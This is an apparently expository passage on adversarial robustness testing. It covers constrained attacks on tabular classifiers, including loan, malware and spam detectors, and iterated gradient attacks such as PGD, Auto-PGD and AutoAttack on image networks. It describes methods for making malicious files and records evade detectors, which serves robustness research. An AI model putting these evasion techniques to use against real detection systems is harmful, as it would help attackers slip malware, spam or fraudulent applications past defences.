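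Two ways of setting the diagonal of Ω have been tested. The first makes Ωᵢᵢ proportional to 1/|ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the correlation between feature i and the correct label. A feature with a correlation of 0.4 can then change four times as much as a feature with a correlation of 0.1. The second uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features according to their contributions. Both allow the largest changes to the most important features. LowProFool, an attack on tabular data, instead mainly changes unimportant features, on the assumption that a human expert checks the important ones.

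A diagonal matrix can stretch the allowed set along the axes but cannot tilt it. In the two-class version of the bank's data, repayment has a correlation of 0.74 with income and 0.62 with debt, so the first rule lets income change about 18% more than debt. It lets an attacker raise income and lower debt just as freely as raise both, even though one customer almost never has both a higher income and a lower debt than another.

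### Features that cannot change

Some features are outside an attacker's control. In the loan table, which comes from the US company Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues froze the 19 features that the lender sets itself. They limited each of the other loan features to its range in the training data, which also excludes any applicant who reports a higher income than any in that data. In the traffic table, they froze 324 of the 756 features.

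Features are frozen with a mask, which lists the features that an attack may change. Erdemir and colleagues built one for EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,381 numbers. They wanted to resist attacks that add bytes to a malicious file without changing what it does. Adding bytes affects the counts of byte values, a related histogram of the bytes' randomness, and information about the file's sections, so the mask allows changes only to those three groups of features.

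The mask is a matrix Ω with ones for the changeable features and zeros for the frozen features. Taken literally, the inequality ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε would place no limit on the frozen features, because the zeros in Ω remove their changes from the norm. The training procedure avoids this by changing only the three permitted groups. Any implementation of a mask needs the same restriction, which sets the frozen entries of δ to zero.

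### A set shaped by the covariance

Ω needs off-diagonal entries to use the correlations between features. Erdemir and colleagues choose it so that ‖Ωδ‖ equals the Mahalanobis length of the change δ. The squared length of Ωδ is δᵀΩᵀΩδ, so this requires ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹. They factor the inverse covariance as Σ⁻¹ = UᵀU and print Ω = Uᵀ, but the correct choice is Ω = U.

The slip matters for anyone who copies the formula. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between income and debt, one valid factor is

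U = (2.29, −2.06; 0, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising income and debt by one unit each gives a length of 1.03, and raising income while lowering debt gives 4.47, as it should. With Uᵀ in place of U the two lengths become 2.53 and 3.83, and much of the distinction between a common change and a rare one disappears.

The search for a harmful change starts at the original input and repeats two operations. First it takes a scaled-gradient step of fixed length. If δ has left the allowed set, it then shrinks the whole change until it fits:

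δ → εδ / ‖Ωδ‖

This rescaling changes only the length of δ, whereas a true projection would move δ to the nearest point in the set, which can also change its direction.

For a linear score, the rescaling prevents the search from finding the worst allowed change. Suppose the bank's score has weights of 2 for income and −1 for debt, and an attacker tries to raise it with a budget of 0.5. The gradient is the same everywhere, so every step points along (2, −1), and rescaling δ keeps it on that line. The search ends by raising income by 0.15 and lowering debt by 0.07, which adds 0.37 to the score. The worst allowed change raises both features and adds 0.59. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as δ changes, so the search may do better, but Ω affects the search direction only indirectly.

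Erdemir and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects Mahalanobis length with plausibility. They call an adversarial example γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. For changes with a Mahalanobis length of at most ε, they derive

√(2C − 2 log γ) ≤ ε

Here C is the log-density at the centre of the Gaussian, where it is highest, and γ is the density at the least probable change considered. The formula follows from the Gaussian's log-density, which is C minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. Every change within a budget of ε therefore has a log-density of at least C − ε²/2, and a smaller budget raises this minimum.

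The proof, however, evaluates the density at the change δ, while the definition uses the density at the changed input. The result therefore applies directly only to an input that starts at the mean. Moving an average customer by a Mahalanobis length of 0.5 leaves the record 88% as probable as before. Moving a customer who is already 3 units from the average another 0.5 outwards passes the same test, but leaves the record only 20% as probable as before. Real tables are also seldom Gaussian, since they contain counts, categories and long tails.

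*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tables, is similarly ambiguous about Mahalanobis distance. It describes the measure as the distance from a point to the data and uses a chi-squared threshold to flag outliers, but its formula measures the distance between the original row and the altered one. To check whether an altered row looks ordinary, a tester should measure its distance from the mean of the data.

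### Malware, credit and spam

To compare these sets, Erdemir and colleagues adversarially trained a four-layer network on attacked inputs from each set in turn, then tested it against attacks designed by others. During training they altered 90% of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones, since an attacker has no reason to make a harmless file look malicious. For a fair comparison, they tuned the budgets so that the average ℓ2 length of the changes was about the same for every set. They report the share of attacked harmful examples that the network still classified as harmful.

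The Windows malware test used 9,000 files from attacks that had won a malware-evasion competition. One attack keeps adding bytes until a known detector's score falls below a threshold. Others append a new section containing 10,000 copies of one byte or text from a Microsoft licence agreement. All of these attacks alter the file itself, so none depends on a set of allowed changes to features. The credit test used data on 155 loan applicants from the German Credit dataset, altered by LowProFool. The spam test used Twitter accounts described by 31 features and an attack that approximates the detector with a simple interpretable model.

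| Allowed set in training | Malware, length 11 | Malware, length 25 | Credit, length 0.3 | Spam, length 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 73% | 73% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Same limit for every feature | 89.3% | 88.4% | 66.4% | 58.3% |
| Limits from label correlation | 90.0% | 89.7% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Limits from Shapley values | 90.3% | 89.5% | 67.6% | 66.5% |
| Covariance of all the data | 89.9% | 88.6% | 67.1% | 69.4% |
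| Covariance of the harmless class | 90.9% | 89.0% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Mask | 92.9% | 95.8% | – | – |

In these columns every unequal set does better than the equal one, though often by little. The credit results are weak evidence because one percentage point is about one and a half applicants, and the network's accuracy on unaltered records was 69.7%, roughly the share of good applicants in the dataset. Erdemir and colleagues write that the unequal sets also did better at every length in the spam test, but their figures contain an exception at length 0.7, where the equal set scored 89.6% and the set based on the covariance of legitimate accounts scored 89.1%.

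A separate test gave a clearer result. It used malicious PDF files altered by EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects inside the file. A network with ordinary training caught 11.1% of the altered files. Training with equal limits raised this to 87.4%, and training with the covariance of harmless files raised it to 92.9%.

On Windows malware, the covariance of harmless files worked better than the covariance of all files at each of the six lengths tested, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Erdemir and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's aim of making a malicious file pass as harmless. The covariance of harmless files steers the changes towards that class, while the covariance of all files also includes differences among malicious files, which don't help a file look harmless. The explanation is reasonable, but the advantage didn't hold for spam, where the covariance of all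 accounts worked better at three of the five lengths.

After a one-step sign attack with ε = 0.5, the spam detector trained with the covariance of legitimate accounts and an average change of length 1 still caught 81.3% of spam accounts. The network trained with equal limits caught 40.2%. Against an iterated ℓ2 attack, also with ε = 0.5, the same two networks caught 93.3% and 90.2%. Most of the difference between the attacks probably comes from their size. The sign step moves all 31 features by 0.5, so its ℓ2 length is 2.78, more than five times that of the iterated attack.

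### What a covariance from past data leaves out

The mask did far better on malware than any covariance did, especially at length 25, where the greedy byte-adding attack built against an undefended network got 25 of 1,000 files past the masked network and 210 past the one trained with the covariance of harmless files. Erdemir and colleagues treat the mask as a best case because they designed it knowing which features these attacks affect. The covariance described only how the features of existing programs vary together, and someone who appends 10,000 zero bytes to a file need not preserve that pattern.

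The bank has the same problem. Suppose an applicant forges a payslip that raises the stated income by one standard deviation and leaves the debt unchanged. This change has a Mahalanobis length of 2.29. A covariance-shaped set of radius 0.5 allows income alone to rise by only 0.22 standard deviations, so a test that uses it excludes the forgery. The box includes the forgery once ε reaches 1. Past records show what customers did when almost nobody was trying to deceive the model, but a forger may find an unusual combination of income and debt the easiest to produce.

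A set of allowed changes shaped by the features' covariance is better suited to testing how a model handles natural variation, or an attacker who has to avoid notice. If the attacker can set some features freely, the tester should start from those features and how hard each is to change. The tester can also combine the two approaches by holding fixed the features the attacker cannot change and using the covariance only for the rest.

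### Exact rules between features

Covariance describes how features tend to vary together, but some features must obey exact rules. For example, a loan record might list 36 monthly payments of 300 and a total of 10,800. A sign step of 1% that raises the payment and lowers the total changes them to 303 and 10,692. The new record is inconsistent, because 36 × 303 = 10,908.

If every loan ran for 36 months, the total would always be 36 times the monthly payment. The data would have no variance in any direction that breaks this rule, so a set of allowed changes based on the covariance would exclude every change that breaks it. Once the bank also offers 60-month loans, the total is the product of two features that both vary, the payment and the term. Covariance captures only linear relationships, so it can no longer express the rule.

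A repair step restores consistency by recomputing one feature from the others. Here it keeps the payment of 303 and the 36 months and replaces the total with 10,908. This reverses the attack's change to the total, which is now 1% above its original value instead of 1% below. Suppose that near this record the loss rises by 1 when the payment goes up by 1%, and by 2 when the total goes down by 1%. The sign step alone would raise the loss by 3. After the repair, the loss is 1 lower than it was before the attack, because the higher payment adds 1 and the higher total subtracts 2.

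The outcome depends on which feature the tester treats as dependent. If the tester keeps the total of 10,692 and recomputes the payment, the payment becomes 297 and the loss rises by 1. The tester can also build the rule into the calculation before taking the step. If the total always changes with the payment, a 1% rise in the payment has a combined effect on the loss of 1 − 2 = −1, so the attack should lower the payment from the start.

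Simonetto and colleagues developed a general method for such rules in their 2021 work. The tester writes each rule as a comparison between formulas, and can join comparisons with "and" or "or". In the Lending Club data, for example, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

The T in the exponents is the number of months. The method turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. For an equation, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides, which is 216 for the contradictory loan record before any scaling. For a rule that a must not exceed b, it is the larger of 0 and a − b. The method adds the penalties of rules joined by "and" and takes the smaller penalty when they are joined by "or".

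Two attacks use penalties for breaking the rules that valid inputs must follow. Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD) is an iterated sign attack that maximises the loss minus the sum of the penalties, with a repair step for rules whose penalties are hard to handle with gradients. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original record, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that do best on three aims: a wrong prediction, a small change and no broken rules. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on random forests, which have no usable gradient.

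The test used 4,000 loans that ended in default and a neural network trained to detect such loans. The comparison included plain projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterated sign attack, with and without a mathematical solver that tried to repair its results.

| Attack on the loan network | Obeyed the rules | Fooled the network | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
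| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

If every error counts, 77.8% of the loans withstand plain PGD, and discarding the invalid records raises that figure to 100%. At most 2.5% of the loans withstand MoEvA2.

The way the attacks search explains this apparent paradox. Adding rules only removes changes from the allowed set, so at a given budget, the share of loans that resist every valid change can't be lower than the share that resist every change. But PGD searched among invalid records, and it was also weak at fooling the network, which MoEvA2 managed for nearly every loan. Ignoring the rules can therefore make the model look too weak if invalid records count as successes, or too strong if they are discarded after a search that never aimed for valid ones.

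On the network traffic, which has 360 rules, plain PGD fooled the detector every time but never produced a valid record. C-PGD also produced no valid records, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to penalties with conflicting gradients. MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of the records after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000.

### Stronger attacks and a common benchmark

Because the genetic search is slow, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improves the gradient attack. The improved version, CAPGD, repairs the record after every step instead of relying on the penalties alone. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, adds part of the previous step to each new one, and halves its step size when progress stalls. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the genetic search only on records where CAPGD fails. The table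 gives the accuracy of five kinds of network on the harmful class of the loan data, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD without repair | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 38.3% | 27.1% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
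| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 30.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The older constrained attack found nothing. Leaving out repair raised TabNet's measured accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%, but it made almost no difference on the phishing and hospital data. Repair recomputes a feature only when a rule sets that feature equal to a formula, and the phishing rules are all inequalities or conditions, such as the rule that a hostname can't be longer than the web address containing it.

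Even CAA can miss changes that would fool the model, because it only searches for them. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the perturbation budget on the loan data from 1 to 5, STG's measured accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The true accuracy under attack cannot have risen, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

*TabularBench*, by the same three researchers (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), uses CAA as the standard attack to compare more than 200 models on botnet traffic, loans, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care. The researchers attack only examples of the harmful or critical class that the model classifies correctly, and count an invalid record as a failed attack. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. All five kinds of network recognised between 92% and 95% of phishing addresses, but their accuracy under attack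 ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 56.7% and STG's from 58.0% to 90.0%. On loans, it raised TabTransformer's from 7.9% to 70.3% but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

The benchmark also compares attacks that ignore the rules with attacks that obey them. Among ordinarily trained models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between how well a model does against the first kind of attack and how well it does against the second, so a tester can't use the easier first test even to rank models. After adversarial training with extra synthetic data, the two results were linearly related for three of the five kinds of network.

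Later work has mostly tried to improve the handling of rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives the rules explicit penalty variables, so a tester can enforce some more strictly than others, and adds a procedure for learning rules from data. It reports gains in success rate of 2.90% to 47.90% over the strongest earlier method. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) repeatedly adjusts altered loan records to bring them closer to satisfying the rules. On the TabularBench loan data, its records fooled the network about as well as those of CAPGD and broke the rules far less. A tester can also generate records from a model of the data, but this does not guarantee that they follow the rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, cites one study that found up to 99% of generated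 samples were infeasible.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) treat unrealistic records more leniently in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Their tool, AURORA, runs attacks with and without a correction that rounds whole-number features and leaves exactly one option active in each categorical feature. It then gives less weight to changes larger than a threshold, which is twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical ones. The weight falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0.1 at twice the threshold, and keeps shrinking beyond that. For example, with three categorical features and absolute medians that add up to 4, the threshold is 10, and a change of length 15 gets a weight of 0.55.

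The discount makes results easier to compare across attacks, but the figure is no longer a share of inputs, and it again depends on the units. If the tester standardises the numerical features, their medians are usually close to zero, and the threshold reflects little besides the number of categories. A hard rule doesn't depend on the units, because 36 payments of 303 add up to 10,908 in any currency.

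### Whether the system enforces the rule

Exact rules can be used only if somebody knows them and writes them down. Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that suited their benchmark, which required known relations between the features. An evaluation will accept impossible records if a rule is missing and overlook real attacks if a rule is too strict.

A rule also restricts an attacker only if the system enforces it. TabularBench assumes that a monitor checks each record and sets aside any that breaks a rule. A bank that computes the total itself has the same protection, because changing the payment automatically changes the total. If the bank instead accepts both figures from a form, the record with a payment of 303 and a total of 10,692 reaches the model, so a realistic test has to include it.

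In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues proposed a defence that adds features recording whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. They required the attack to keep these extra features consistent. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network, and from 100% to 0% on network traffic. But a bank would compute the extra features from the application, so a real attacker wouldn't have to keep them consistent by hand. An attack with a repair step could likewise recompute them after every change. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from making harmful changes harder to find, without removing them.

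## Searching in many steps instead of one

When the loss surface is curved, a single sign step can lower the loss instead of raising it. An iterated attack can often avoid this by recomputing the gradient at each step.

### A loss that curves inside the box

Take an input with two features, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by

0.1a + 0.05b − ab

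The last term is an interaction between the two features. At the original input, the derivatives are 0.1 and 0.05. Both are positive, so the sign step moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.15 there, but it falls by 0.85.

| Corner (a, b) | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| (1, −1) | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
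| (−1, −1) | −0.15 | −1.15 |

The most harmful change is (1, −1). The corner (−1, 1) is nearly as harmful, although it points against the initial gradient.

How well the single step works depends on the budget ε, the most that each feature can change. The sign step changes the loss by 0.15ε − ε². For ε below 0.05, no other change within the budget raises the loss more. At ε = 0.3, the sign step lowers the loss by 0.045, while changing the features by (0.3, −0.3) raises it by 0.105. The one-step attack fails at this larger budget even though the attacker has more changes to choose from.

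### The iterated sign attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended the sign step to many steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the version with random starts the standard test, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the box.
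2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by the step size α in the direction given by the sign of its derivative.
4. Clip the result, so that any feature more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest limit. Pixels must also stay within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the budget for computation allows, restart from another random point, and count the input as misclassified if any of the runs causes an error.

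In symbols, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

where Π stands for the clipping. With α = ε, a single step from the original input is the one-step attack again. Every step costs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 100 steps with 20 restarts cost about 2,000 times as much as one step.

The number of steps has to suit the step size. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale in each step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. That is enough to move a pixel from the centre of the box to its edge, but crossing from one side to the other takes 16 steps, so a pixel that starts off in the wrong direction may not reach the correct side before the steps run out.

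### Step size, random starts and restarts

In the curved example, a search that starts at the origin with steps of 0.25 first moves to (0.25, 0.25). The derivatives there are −0.15 and −0.20, so the next step goes back to (0, 0). Taking more steps doesn't help, because the search keeps alternating between these two points.

With steps of 0.04, the search moves to (0.04, 0.04) and then to (0.08, 0.08). There the derivative is 0.02 for a and −0.03 for b, so the search begins to increase a and decrease b. It continues through (0.12, 0.04) and (0.16, 0) and reaches (1, −1) after 29 steps in total. It leaves the diagonal because it lands on the stretch between 0.05 and 0.1, where the two derivatives have opposite signs. Steps of 0.25 skip that stretch.

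A random start can avoid the problem without a smaller step. At (0.3, −0.2), for example, the derivatives have opposite signs, and four steps of 0.25 lead to (1, −1). With this step size, nearly nine in ten random starting points in the square lead to one of the two harmful corners.

Restarts matter when some harmful corners raise the loss more than others. With very small steps, about 52% of starting points lead to (1, −1) and the rest to (−1, 1). If the classifier makes an error only once the loss has risen by 1, a single run finds the error about half the time. Five runs all miss it about 2% of the time.

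### Losses in which features interact

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) found that how well sign steps work on a curved loss depends on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each feature separately, and its other entries describe interactions between features. Sign steps compare well with ordinary gradient steps if the Hessian is fairly concentrated on its diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is much larger than the average one. In the curved example, the diagonal entries are both 0 and the interaction entries are both −1, so the loss curves only along the diagonals of the square, and the two eigenvalues have the same size.

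Rotating a loss can slow down sign steps without affecting gradient steps. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 1 in the direction at right angles to it. The safe size of a gradient step depends only on the larger number. The safe size of a sign step depends on

L∞ = the largest value of ‖Hv‖₁ when no entry of v exceeds 1 in size

where H is the Hessian and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If the two directions lie along the feature axes, L∞ is 11. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, it is 20, and for the same gradient the safe sign step is a little over half as long.

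Balles and colleagues tested this by running both methods for 100 steps on artificial quadratic losses. Ordinary gradient descent did far better when the eigenvalues were similar and the directions of curvature were far from aligned with the axes, while sign descent did better when one eigenvalue dominated and the directions were roughly aligned with the axes.

A scaled-gradient step also escapes the trap in the curved example. A sign step of 0.25 has a Euclidean length of 0.35. A scaled-gradient step of that length goes from the origin to (0.32, 0.16), where the derivatives are −0.06 and −0.27. The next step therefore changes mostly b and reaches (0.24, −0.19), and further steps lead to (1, −1). A sign step from the same point would have moved both features back equally, because it ignores the difference in size between −0.06 and −0.27.

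The theory concerns training, where the variables are a network's weights. Other researchers have found that training losses have both favourable properties, at least to some degree. But an attack depends on how the loss curves with respect to the inputs, such as pixels or the columns of a table, and those findings don't show that.

### Measuring how linear networks are

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linear behaviour of networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested a strict version of this idea. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means their inputs fall into a very large number of regions, each with its own linear formula. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line through the inputs crosses from one region into another. They applied it to the line from an image to its successfully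 attacked version and to lines of the same length in random directions.

The line from an image to its attacked version crossed many linear regions, whereas it would stay within one if the network were linear around the image. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the image datasets, the sign direction had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the sign direction had fewer pieces for about a quarter of the lines.

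Many small kinks would matter little if the gradient stayed about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients in the regions along the way to the attacked version. They differed by more than 250% on average, which suggests that the gradient at the starting point does not describe the whole step.

Carlini and Wagner had found that the score of the target class changes almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example. Both results can hold, because they measured one score in one direction, while the gradient has a component for every pixel. These components can change a great deal while their changes largely cancel out along a particular line. The sign step can also succeed with an inaccurate gradient if enough of the signs are right, and Sotoudeh and Thakur measured lines on which it had succeeded.

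They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Accuracy measurements show that a single step is often not nearly sufficient for these networks, even though having fewer pieces might suggest it would be.

### One step and many steps on the same networks

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Even at ε = 2 out of 255, one step cut the network's accuracy roughly in half. Raising the budget to 32 made almost no difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only at much larger budgets, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The iterated attack was stronger for every budget below 48. One would expect the one-step attack's plateau between 2 and 32 if many single steps overshoot, as in the curved example.

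Mądry and colleagues trained networks on iterated attacks and then tested them with increasingly thorough searches. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested networks from the same group with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images differed slightly between the two sets of tests (98.8% and 98.53% on MNIST, 87.3% and 87.14% on CIFAR-10), so they may not have used exactly the same networks.

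| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On a defended MNIST network, the one-step attack produces an error rate of 4.4%, while AutoAttack produces 11.5%, more than two and a half times as high. Going from one step to 100 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and adding 20 restarts lowered it by another 2.5. Extra steps and restarts hardly matter for an undefended network, because one step already reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network to 6.4%. The difference between the attacks is largest for networks that are supposed to be robust, which are the ones testers most need to measure accurately.

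To examine the points the searches found, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each dataset and ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. The loss dipped between two of these endpoints, as it does between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the curved example. Some harmful changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image.

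Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would find much better changes than the iterated sign attack. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, where AutoAttack lowered the figures by less than two points. It failed badly for many other networks, including some with defences based on different ideas.

### Automatic step sizes and a better loss

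*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified the fixed step size as one reason for such failures. Croce and Hein ran the iterated attack for 1,000 steps with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so the number of steps in a published test is a poor measure of how thorough the test was.

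Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and reduces it when progress stalls. Each new position combines 75% of the latest step with 25% of the previous movement. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
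- The best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the attack didn't halve the step size at that check.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The early, large steps explore the box and the later ones refine the result.

The curved example shows how this works without the movement carried over from earlier steps. From the origin, the search moves back and forth along the diagonal with a step size of 2, then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The fifth halving, after step 80, reduces the step size to 0.0625. The search then lands on the stretch where the derivatives have opposite signs and reaches the corner (1, −1) 18 steps later, just before the run ends. A search with only 50 steps would have fewer steps left after its last useful halving and would stop before reaching the corner.

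The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the network's score for the correct class is 200 higher than for any other, the other probabilities are below 10⁻⁸⁶, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack doesn't change the input. Dividing all the scores by 10 would restore the gradient without changing any prediction. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead an attack even though harmful changes exist.

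Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified input it is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, as do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The loss rises to 0 when the second class catches up with the correct one. On 43 networks defended against attacks in the box, the best fixed-step attack with the cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the new one.

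The formula needs at least three classes, and the version that targets a particular wrong class needs four. Neither works as written for two-class models, such as the bank's and most malware and spam detectors. A tester can instead use the difference between the two scores, which avoids the vanishing gradient but depends on the scores' scale.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four searches and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

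- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the score-ratio loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks from published work on defences, excluding those with random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one network, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

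The table shows why the combination matters. It gives the accuracy remaining after each search for the two networks from Mądry's group and for defences by Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for the first and last CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.031 for the other two.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
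| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would rank Pang's network first among the four CIFAR-10 networks, by almost 10 points, although the score-ratio attack and FAB each reduce its accuracy to zero. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and random search worked best. Random search also reduced accuracy on the MNIST network more than any of the three gradient attacks did. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports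 for its own networks.

### RobustBench and newer attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public ranking of image classifiers. The ranking uses AutoAttack with fixed budgets and has grown to more than 120 evaluations. Because designers might tailor their defences to AutoAttack, the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for a specific defence. They also invite better attacks on the RobustBench website. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the ranking's standard tool.

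A recent defence shows why attacks need to be adapted to the system they test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a second classifier, which compares an image's internal features with a prototype (a kind of average) for each class and picks the class whose prototype is nearest. The prototypes depend partly on the first classifier's predictions and can change abruptly when a prediction changes, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Wang therefore also runs AutoAttack on smoother substitutes, including the original classifier, and tests whether the resulting images fool the full system.

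Much recent work on general attacks aims to get the same result with less computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, presented in April 2026) starts Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the score ratio. The best version begins with a few extra steps that push the image away from an unlikely class. The table compares this version with the standard ones on two networks at ε = 8/255.

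| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy, time | TinyImageNet: accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28%, 272 s | 37.43%, 648 s |
| Score ratio | 68.23%, 276 s | 32.52%, 647 s |
| Best combined version | 67.44%, 275 s | 31.40%, 648 s |
| Score ratio, nine target classes | 67.29%, 1,938 s | 31.28%, 3,294 s |

The combined version comes within 0.15 points of the slower attack in at most a fifth of the time. Reversing the order of the two losses made the combined version worse.

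Comparisons like this depend on how much computation each attack gets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the AttackBench benchmark, which gives every gradient attack the same number of forward and backward passes and scores each one by how close it comes to the best result that all the attacks together found. That best result still comes from searches, so a change to the input that every attack misses doesn't lower any attack's score.

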